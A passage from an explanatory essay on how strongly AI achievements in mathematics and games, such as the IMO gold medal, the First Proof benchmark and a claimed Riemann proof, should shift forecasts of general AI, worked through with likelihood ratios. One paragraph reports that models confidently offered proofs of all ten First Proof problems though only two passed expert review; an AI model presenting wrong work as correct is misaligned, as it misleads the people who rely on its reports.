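The hypothesis about 2035 concerns one system with many abilities, so one network that masters ten fields is stronger evidence for it than ten networks that each master one. The single network's ten successes aren't independent evidence, because they share a cause, but that cause may be the breadth of ability that people are looking for.

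Help from people raises the chance of success even if the hypothesis is false, which makes the Riemann proof somewhat ambiguous evidence. Levent Alpöge says, in an account Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler "toy" setting, and that Claude then took the lead. Most of OpenAI's October results needed much less guidance but answered easier questions, so it isn't obvious whether they are better evidence than the Riemann proof of what a model can do alone.

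A system is also more likely to pass a test that resembles its training data, whether or not it is closer to general AI. To avoid this problem, 11 mathematicians launched First Proof in February 2026, a set of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that existing models confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two passed expert review. OpenAI tried an unreleased model and believed that at least six of its proofs were probably right, though mathematicians soon found possible errors in at least one of those. Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, repeated the exercise in June with ten new problems and released the referees' reports with the AI's answers. In both rounds, readers can count the failures as well as the successes.

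Experiments like those on Gato are the most direct way to find out whether a skill carries over. Without such an experiment, a company's opinion that it will carry over is a forecast. When OpenAI (2026) announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture, it argued that a model able to hold a complicated argument together would also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is plausible, but the proof didn't test it.

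### When success is no surprise

Whether informed people expected a success is the hardest of these questions to answer afterwards, because almost everyone remembers having expected it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, avoided this problem by writing down his probabilities in advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky had given it at least 16%.

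Christiano said that an AI winning a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", which means a likelihood ratio of two (Yudkowsky's 16% divided by Christiano's 8%). If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain much less, because 92% divided by 84% is only about 1.1. He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would double his odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating the medal as twice as likely if such AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't.

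One reader objected that a single bet, on a question neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had studied much, shouldn't double anyone's trust in Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. Christiano largely agreed. Another reader pointed out that a collection of narrow tools might win gold in a lucky year. Several problems in the 2015 olympiad suited specialized solvers, and a program built for those problems might have scored 35 points out of 42 without being able to solve the hardest one.

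AI did win gold in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. By then the medal was much less informative than it had looked in 2022. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that five of that year's six problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was so hard that failing it meant little. Google's Deep Think had solved a harder problem than any of the five in May. Someone who had ignored AI since 2022 should have changed their estimate a good deal on hearing about the medal, but someone who had followed the field had mostly done so already. (Epoch AI did consider it an advance in reliability, since the models had only one try at each proof.)

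The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised forecasters, who only a week earlier had expected one around 2035. Yudkowsky's point about the canary was that people had chosen this problem in advance, so nobody could say that AI had just solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it.

A surprising result isn't necessarily strong evidence. Suppose a proof in 2026 had a 4% chance if the hypothesis about 2035 is true and a 2% chance if it is false. The proof would surprise people either way, but it would only double the odds, raising an estimate of 20% to 33%. Understanding AI suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, which amounts to claiming that the two chances were close.

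### A game player and a theorem prover

The five questions give quite different answers for AlphaGo Zero and for the OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026.

| | AlphaGo Zero | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Other abilities of the same system | None, since it played only Go | Many, since it was a general-purpose reasoning model |
| Work done by hand | Rules of the game and a search method, but no human games | No training specifically for mathematics and no special set-up for finding proofs |
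| Expectations | People expected strong play after AlphaGo, but not such fast learning from nothing | The problem had been open for nearly 80 years, and most experts believed the opposite answer |
| Novelty of the test | New games under familiar rules | A proof that nobody had |
| Carry-over | None without training another network | Likely within mathematics, uncertain beyond it |

Experts had believed the opposite answer, so the model couldn't have succeeded by repeating what mathematicians generally thought. It also took its main tools from algebraic number theory, which few people had expected to help with this problem. However, OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and it announced this success without reporting how many of the others the model had failed to solve.

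With guessed numbers, a superhuman Go program might have a 90% chance of appearing if the hypothesis about 2035 is true and an 80% chance if it is false, so its appearance would raise an estimate of 20% to 22%. The geometry proof might have chances of 30% and 10%, which would raise the same estimate to 43%. A reader who thinks mathematical ability can grow without much general ability might replace the 10% with 25%, which would raise the estimate only to 23%. More proofs would be likely on both views, so researchers would have to test the same model on work outside mathematics to settle the disagreement.

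The chance that a network can learn to read one more kind of X-ray is now close to 100%, whether or not deep learning is leading to general AI. If the chance is 99% if it is and 98% if it isn't, the network's success should raise a 20% estimate that deep learning is leading to general AI to about 20.2%.
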